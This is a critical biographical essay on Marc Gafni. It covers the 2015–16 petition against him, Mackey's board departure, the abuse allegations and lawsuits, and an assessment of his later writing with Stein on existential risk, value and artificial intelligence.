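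The Center's board declared its full support for Gafni, who was its director and one of its founders. By contrast, the founders of Bayit Hadash had earlier dismissed him, and Simon had dropped his book. Wilber took a 90-day leave of absence, then announced that he would return to the Wisdom Council and called Gafni a "gifted teacher".

### Mackey, the petition and the disavowals

The Center's best-known backer was John Mackey, co-founder and chief executive of the supermarket chain Whole Foods and a promoter of "conscious capitalism", a business-ethics movement. He was on the Wisdom Council by April 2013 and later chaired the Center's executive board, though an undated biography of Gafni, VoiceAmerica's *Marc Gafni*, names the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard as co-chair. Oppenheimer (2015) reported in the New York Times article *A Spiritual Leader Gains Stature, Trailed by a Troubled Past*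 that Mackey hosted board meetings at his Texas ranch and called Gafni "a bold visionary". The Whole Foods website carried seven videos of the two men in conversation.

Oppenheimer's article appeared on 25 December 2015 and described both Gafni's new prominence and the accusations against him. Gafni told him that the old claims were exaggerated and came from professional resentment. Five days later David Ingber, a New York rabbi and former student of Gafni's, posted a petition calling on supporters to cut all financial and institutional ties with him. More than 100 rabbis and other Jewish leaders were the first to sign, and the petition eventually gathered nearly 3,500 signatures.

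The Forward's *Whole Foods CEO John Mackey Leaves Marc Gafni’s Think Tank* reprints the list of signers, which includes many people who had known his work well. Berman, Telushkin, Firestone and Waskow had all defended him in 2004. Ner-David had founded Bayit Hadash with him, and Daniel Landes had watched him win over a sceptical audience in a Tel Aviv living room in the 1990s. Shaul Magid, the historian of the Izbica school, also signed. The signers said that they were not a panel of judges, but they also accused Gafni of violating "every ethical and legal standard known to us", a finding no court had made.

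Some 25 New Age leaders published their own disavowal, according to a January 2016 report in JTA's archive. They included Deepak Chopra and Andrew Harvey, whom the Center had listed on its Wisdom Council less than three years earlier. The leaders said they based their view on direct experience, investigation or talks with trusted allies. A group of former close students also published a letter against Gafni. The Esalen Institute, a Californian retreat centre with a Gafni workshop booked for February, said it was reconsidering, and his teacher page later disappeared from its website, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *A Disgraced Rabbi Re-Emerges and His Past Is There Waiting for Him*.

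Gafni said he had never presented himself "as someone who didn't sleep with students", but maintained that his critics exaggerated and were pursuing a vendetta. He also told Kestenbaum that the campaign hardly concerned his present work, because he had left spiritual teaching to run an "activist think tank". This was not entirely true, since an affiliate of the Center announced that he would teach a year-long course on tantra. In The Forward's *New Age Institute Defends Accused Molester*, the Center said it had reviewed extensive documents and professional evaluations and trusted that the claims of harassment and abuse were false. The Center was vouching for its own founder, so its statement carries less weight than an outside inquiry would.

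Mackey was no longer board chair by early April 2016. The Forward presented his departure as a blow to Gafni. Gafni's spokesman replied that chairs always left the board at the end of their terms and that there had been "no break". The Center also denied that Mackey had resigned and said he had completed his term, according to JTA's *Marc Gafni’s group disputes report that Whole Foods CEO ‘resigned’ board*. Whole Foods called Mackey's involvement his "personal business", but protesters gathered outside one of its Manhattan stores in May.

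Mackey's statement in The Forward's *Whole Foods CEO Remains Loyal to Marc Gafni Despite Abuse Claims* supports the claim that he did not break with Gafni personally. He condemned sexual abuse but said that he presumed Gafni innocent and refused to join those condemning him. He did not explain why he had left the board, though the campaign may have hastened his departure.

### Kabakov's account and the lawsuits

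In January 2016 Sara Kabakov identified herself in the Forward as the woman who, according to Rosenblatt's column, had been 13 at the time. Gafni (2016) replied in the same newspaper that November in *Marc Gafni Tells His Story*. He wrote that she had been 14 and he 19, that they had been teenagers in love with only limited physical contact, and that he had not known her age was an issue. He said he regretted the relationship and apologised for any pain it had caused her, but accused her of spreading damaging falsehoods.

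Experts on sexual abuse told The Forward that a year's difference in Kabakov's age had no legal importance, since she would have been too young to consent under New York law at either age. Gafni also relied on a polygraph test in which the examiner found no deception. Jane Eisner, the paper's editor, checked the report and found that three of the five questions were about acts Kabakov had never alleged. The other two were about a love letter he said she had sent him, which she denied writing. The examiner had advised against asking about the letter because memories of a letter change over nearly 30 years. The test therefore did not address the main dispute, whether he had forced her. In *Marc Gafni Told His Side of the Story. Now His Accuser Responds*, Kabakov rejected his claim that she was part of a smear campaign and said she had described her own experience.

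In January 2018, Gafni again said that his actions had been consensual and that polygraph tests proved his innocence, this time on the television programme *Dr. Phil*, according to The Forward's *Accused Child Molester Marc Gafni Defends Himself On ‘Dr. Phil’*. Judy Mitzner, the woman from the youth group, had also spoken publicly under her own name by then.

Neither woman could have sued at that point, because New York required people abused as children to bring civil claims by the age of 23. In 2019 the state passed the Child Victims Act, which extended the limit and opened a one-year window for older claims. Feldman reported in *Marc Gafni Named In Latest Sexual Abuse Lawsuit Against Yeshiva University* that an anonymous plaintiff sued Gafni and the university that August. She alleged that he had abused her when she was 16 and that the university had employed him in its youth programme.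 Kabakov and Mitzner sued Gafni and the university under the same law in 2020. No report of a judgment, settlement or dismissal in either case has come to light.

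## The turn to existential risk and AI, 2017–2026

While the accusations against him continued in the press and in court, Gafni widened his subject from the self to the universe, and then to the survival of the species. The first shift came in *A Return to Eros* (2017), which he wrote with his partner, Kristina Kincaid. The book treats eros as a principle of the universe, whereas *The Mystery of Love* had described it as the feeling of being on the inside of one's own life. CosmoErotic Humanism, which he later developed with Stein, also treats eros as a principle of the universe.

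Gafni's turn to existential risk is harder to date. The earliest clear, dated mention is in a November 2022 interview with the podcaster Aubrey Marcus for *Toward A New Story*. Gafni praised the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom as part of "the existential risk gang" and repeated Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He called Ord's book "numbers crunching", though Ord offers the figure as a rough personal judgement. Gafni already had an established vocabulary for the subject and was finishing a book on part of it with Stein, so he had probably taken it up some time before.

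His weekly online broadcast doesn't establish when he turned to existential risk. One Mountain, Many Paths' *Sensemaking in a Time Between Worlds* dates broadcast 421 to 3 November 2024, so the series began in October 2016 if he never missed a week. In 2024 its standing description was of a response to existential risk through a "New Story", but he could have added that wording at any point. The topics also range widely, and in June 2025 he devoted three talks in a row to reincarnation.

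### Hubbard, Stein and Schmachtenberger

The futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, who co-chaired the Center's board, published *Conscious Evolution* in 1998. Gafni and Stein use the same term for the moment when a species understands the evolutionary process it belongs to and can choose to align with it, which is good evidence that she influenced how they think about the future. Her book with Gafni, *Whole Mate*, is about relationships. The Center for World Philosophy and Religion was publishing excerpts from it in June 2025, six years after her death.

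Gafni's account of what causes existential risk owes more to Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes on threats to civilisation and calls their underlying causes "generator functions". *Rise of the Emergentsia 2*, an essay about Schmachtenberger's ideas, quotes a June 2018 post, apparently his, on how to solve these generator functions. The notes to an interview titled *Daniel Schmachtenberger* list win-lose games and the difference between complicated and complex systems among his themes. The same ideas appear in the forty-two propositions that Gafni, Stein and Wilber published in 2024 under the name David J. Temple. In the 2025 edition, *Homo Amor Manifesto*, Proposition 8 traces the "generator functions" to a "global intimacy disorder", and Proposition 9 opens with win/lose metrics and complicated systems that dominate complex ones. Gafni, Stein and Wilber seem to have added the diagnosis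 of an intimacy disorder themselves.

Gafni probably came to existential risk through Stein, who also works on catastrophic risk at the Civilization Research Institute. According to the foreword to the *Manifesto*, Stein has a leading role in Schmachtenberger's "Civilization Emerging Project". Stein's phrase "a time between worlds", from the title of his 2018 article on cosmo-erotic humanism, became one of Gafni's stock expressions.

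Gafni, however, said in *Infinite Intimate*, a 2025 dialogue with the philosopher Matthew Segall, that he and Stein had concluded that only a new story could answer the meta-crisis "when we started the think tank". The Center's pages from 2013 don't support this. They describe a spiritual and educational project with Stein only as an adviser. The Center's present mission is to change culture in response to existential and catastrophic risk, and Gafni seems to have read this later purpose back into the founding.

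The Center had its present name by October 2023. Gafni told Segall that they had used the word "spirituality" in 2010 to be "appropriate" and later wanted religion "front and center". The Center also has new backers in Wouter Torfs and Stephanie Valcke, the business leaders who wrote the foreword and are co-presidents of its holding organisation, the Office for the Future. They met Gafni in France in the summer of 2016, a few months after Mackey left the board, and have studied with him for about eight years.

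### The case for a shared story

*First Principles and First Values* is dated October 2023 and came out in 2024. The foreword to the later edition compares its pseudonym to the unnamed writers of the Vedas and the Zohar, and on their podcast Gafni and Stein talk about "David" as a housemate who leaves them notes. Because of the pseudonym, a reader can't tell which of the three men is responsible for an argument.

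Temple's *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"* calls the book's propositions "telegraphic" and says full arguments will follow in later volumes. It rejects both the conservative defense of a fixed list of values and the materialist view that only what physics describes is real. Its main example of the modern error is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who treats values as human inventions. It holds that value belongs to the universe as much as matter does, and that value is eternal but still evolves.

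Gafni told Segall how he connects this to survival. He argued that every existential risk is a global problem and so requires global coordination. In his account, coordination requires resonance, resonance requires coherence, coherence requires intimacy, and intimacy requires a shared story of value. Without that story, he said, "we actually don't have a chance". He didn't define resonance or coherence, and they add little to the argument. His two main claims are that cooperation requires intimacy and that intimacy requires shared values. He supported the second by citing his work with couples, whom he first asks about the values they share.

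Couples are a poor guide to how states behave. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972, and both backed the campaign that eradicated smallpox. They had no common story of value, but they feared the same war, and satellites let each side check the other's missiles. Stein came closest to answering this objection when he told Segall that modern war would leave no survivors, and that far more of humanity therefore agrees in wanting to avoid it. If the wish to survive counts as the shared value, the treaties fit the theory, but then rivals can already cooperate without a new account of the cosmos. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that agreements might last longer between states that shared more values. The United States, for example, left the 1972 missile-defence treaty in 2002.

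Segall objected that Iranians and Israelis were at war even though they are trying to protect values that are "not all that different". Gafni answered that Iran's government funds "death cults" and that he would not put the two governments on the same moral level. Segall said he had meant the peoples. If the peoples largely agree and the governments fight, the conflict is at least partly due to who holds power, which a better story won't necessarily change.

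Gafni also needs the story to be true, and the argument from coordination doesn't show that it is. People can cooperate around a false belief if they share it. Harari holds this view, and Gafni answered him in four consecutive broadcasts in September and October 2024. The two men agree on more than the broadcasts suggest, since both think that stories hold large societies together. Gafni argued that a story which unites people is never wholly fictional, because its power to unite comes from some match with reality, and he called the opposite view "the hidden premise of all totalitarianism". But the match could be quite ordinary, as when a myth unites a people because it fits their fears.

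### Which layer comes first

The authors divide civilisation into three layers. Infrastructure is the physical world of buildings and technology, social structure is law, government and business, and superstructure is the worldviews and stories that give a society its meaning. They accept that all three depend on one another, and Gafni told Segall that better regulation and better detection of bioweapons are necessary. They still call superstructure the "root cause" and conclude that changing the story is the most effective way to change the rest.

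They take the terms from the anthropologist Marvin Harris, by way of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Harris believed roughly the reverse, that the way a society feeds and reproduces itself does most to shape its institutions and ideas. Reversing his view is legitimate but requires an argument, and they write only "it is our view" in the introduction. It is also hard to see how one layer can be the root if all three are "continually co-arising".

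Gafni's historical case is the Renaissance. He told Marcus that Leonardo and his contemporaries could not cure the Black Death village by village, so they told a new story about God, man and value, and modernity followed. But Leonardo was born in 1452, about a century after the plague first swept Europe. Historians also give a good deal of credit to changes in infrastructure and social structure, namely the printing press and the higher wages that survivors could demand after so many workers had died.

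### Intimacy in atoms and nations

The book's best-known device is a formula:

Intimacy = Shared Identity × [Relative] Otherness × Mutuality (Recognition + Feeling + Value + Purpose)

The authors caution that the formula is not mathematics. Its symbols are an attempt to define intimacy precisely, and there is nothing to measure. The multiplication signs do usefully suggest that intimacy vanishes if either identity or otherness does, since two people with nothing in common are strangers and two who have merged completely are no longer separate people who can be intimate.

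The authors apply it to the first atoms, which formed about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when electrons and nuclei joined. In their account, the particles gain a shared identity as an atom, yet each remains what it was, which supplies the otherness. The particles "recognize" each other, in the sense of placing attention, and feel each other through a "proto-desire" to touch and form larger unions. The authors consider the atom a new value in the universe, and its parts to have a common purpose because together they do what none could do alone.

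The authors treat a nation's parties, agencies and regions as parts of a whole. Each part keeps some independence but identifies with the whole, recognises and feels for the others, and shares their values and aims. This shared identity breaks down when the factions see politics only as winning and losing. If a state abolishes their differences, the result is fusion, which the authors equate with totalitarianism. They apply the same pattern to relations between countries and want federations of strong nations and religions, without a single global culture.

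The political half is sensible and doesn't depend on the physics. Most readers will object to the physics, because electrical attraction explains why an electron stays near a nucleus, and adding a desire to be there predicts nothing further. The authors reply that intimacy is both continuous and discontinuous across nature, so an atom's version is very unlike a person's. They cite the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who also attributed a kind of feeling to the simplest things. That is a respectable minority position, but they also say that hydrogen and oxygen are configurations of intimacy "not poetically, but literally". In *Value Cracked Open*, Gafni and Stein (2026) widen the gap between a particle's desire and a person's, since Gafni says that particles don't choose and that need and desire are the same thing at that level. If a particle's desire involves no choice and always does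 what the force does, it is hard to distinguish from the force.

The paper also says that atoms formed "contrary to the ostensible second law of thermodynamics". Their formation is consistent with that law, because an electron gives off light when it binds to a nucleus, and total disorder still rises.

### From what evolves to what is good

Even if the universe tends toward greater intimacy, it doesn't follow that intimacy is good. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore later called a related mistake the "naturalistic fallacy". The authors acknowledge the objection and refer readers to Proposition 37, where they say that "anthro-ontology" overcomes it. Anthro-ontology is their term for the idea that human experience, rightly understood, reveals what reality is like. On this view, nobody has to derive values from bare facts, because the facts already contain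 value, which people find in their own desires.

Gafni gave Segall the example of the need to feel intended. He argued that if people need to feel that the universe wants them here, that need discloses that it does. But people also need the dead to come back, and that need doesn't show that they will. Stein went further and said that the universe values whatever evolution selects, which would have to include the smallpox virus before it was declared eradicated in 1980. The book's answer is a category of "anti-value", but if the universe produces both value and anti-value, its history can't show which is which. *A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, an essay on the book, lists "unilateral goodness" as one of its three complaints.

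Gafni and Stein's real safeguard is clarification, and here Gafni returns to Leiner. Only a clarified desire counts, and *What the &#%! Is Value?* (2025) defines value as "clarified desire". The book gives a fuller procedure than Gafni's earlier writing, with seven steps and three forms of clarification: common sense, contemplation and "transfiguration". Other people can check only the first of these forms, so the difficulty with Zimri remains.

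### "The death of our humanity"

Gafni and Stein distinguish two forms of existential risk. One is the death of humanity, meaning extinction. They call awareness of it the "second shock of existence", the first being each person's discovery that they will die. The P2P Foundation's *Differences Between the First and the Second Shock of Existence* reproduces a passage in which Temple argues that the first shock produced religion, art and law, and that the second must now produce a new understanding of value. The accompanying list of extinction risks includes runaway AI, peak phosphorus and the end of the Bretton Woods economic order, though few people who study extinction would list the last of these.

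The other form is "the death of our humanity", in which people survive but lose choice, agency and a sense of self. Bostrom and Ord already count a dismal future as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, because it would destroy humanity's prospects as surely as extinction. Gafni uses the term for harms that are already under way and that people might still reverse, so his evidence for manipulation today is not yet evidence of an existential risk in their sense.

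This second form leads him to AI. He told Marcus that websites constantly test which sequences of content get a response, then use the results to target each user, who believes the resulting choices are free. He summed this up as "upgraded algorithms, and downgraded human beings". Harari, whom Gafni treats as an opponent, had given a similar warning in 2018 about downgraded humans misusing upgraded computers. The authors call the outcome TechnoFeudalism, a planet-wide system of behavioural control in the hands of a few, and Proposition 41 describes it as "our default future".

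Stein gives the most persuasive version of this argument in *Value Cracked Open*, and it does not depend on the claim that atoms have desire. A recommendation system learns from what people respond to, but people respond to things they don't want on reflection, much as they eat sugar because their taste for it evolved when it was scarce. The system reinforces these responses and learns from them until the desires themselves change. He expects generative AI to make this worse, because it can produce whatever a person responds to.

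Gafni published two books on the subject in 2025. In *The Existential Risk of Technology* (June), he rejects the idea that technology is neutral and describes a "tech plex" that connects people without making them intimate. The other, *Value Is a Feeling and Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Feel*, grew out of talks, and its title is its thesis. According to a reader's summary by jbaesler (2025) in *AI*, Gafni describes three waves of technology: social media that capture attention, chatbots that give the impression of a smart and funny person, and AI agents that will serve as teachers, therapists and even parents, and that people will turn to for love even though the agents will feel nothing.

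If value is a feeling and machines have no feelings, they can't value anything, however well they talk about values. Gafni adds in *Value Cracked Open* that all intelligence rests on desire and that separating the two will produce a Frankenstein. Stein objected that AI "sure seems" as if it might start wanting things, and Gafni did not really answer. A chess program pursues checkmate without wanting it, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way, so a machine's lack of feeling does not protect against the death of humanity.

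The claim also fits badly with the rest of the philosophy. Gafni says in the same conversation that "everything is a script of desire", down to the quark, and that AI is distinguished by lacking one. But computers are made of quarks, which have desire on his account. Wilber's work suggests a way to resolve this. He distinguishes self-organising things, such as cells, from artefacts that somebody assembles, so the atoms in a chip could have faint desires while the chip had none. Gafni would still have to show that a system that learns from its own results is an artefact in this sense, which he doesn't try to do in that conversation.

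The fuller treatment was to be the first volume of *Exit the Silicon Maze*, on rebuilding value and protecting human freedom in an age of AI. The Center for World Philosophy and Religion's *Conversations with David J. Temple* still listed it as forthcoming on 16 January 2026, and no sign of its publication has appeared since. Six podcast episodes between October 2025 and that date drew on it. In the first two, Gafni and Stein described attention as a basic value of the universe and blamed the meta-crisis on a "Planetary Attention Disorder". In November they argued that every right protects a form of desire and proposed a new "right to attention", the nearest they came to a policy. The next episode linked the loss of shared value to rising suicide rates, and the last two returned to the definitions of value and eros. In later episodes with Wilber, the three men still promised formal statements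 in "forthcoming volumes".
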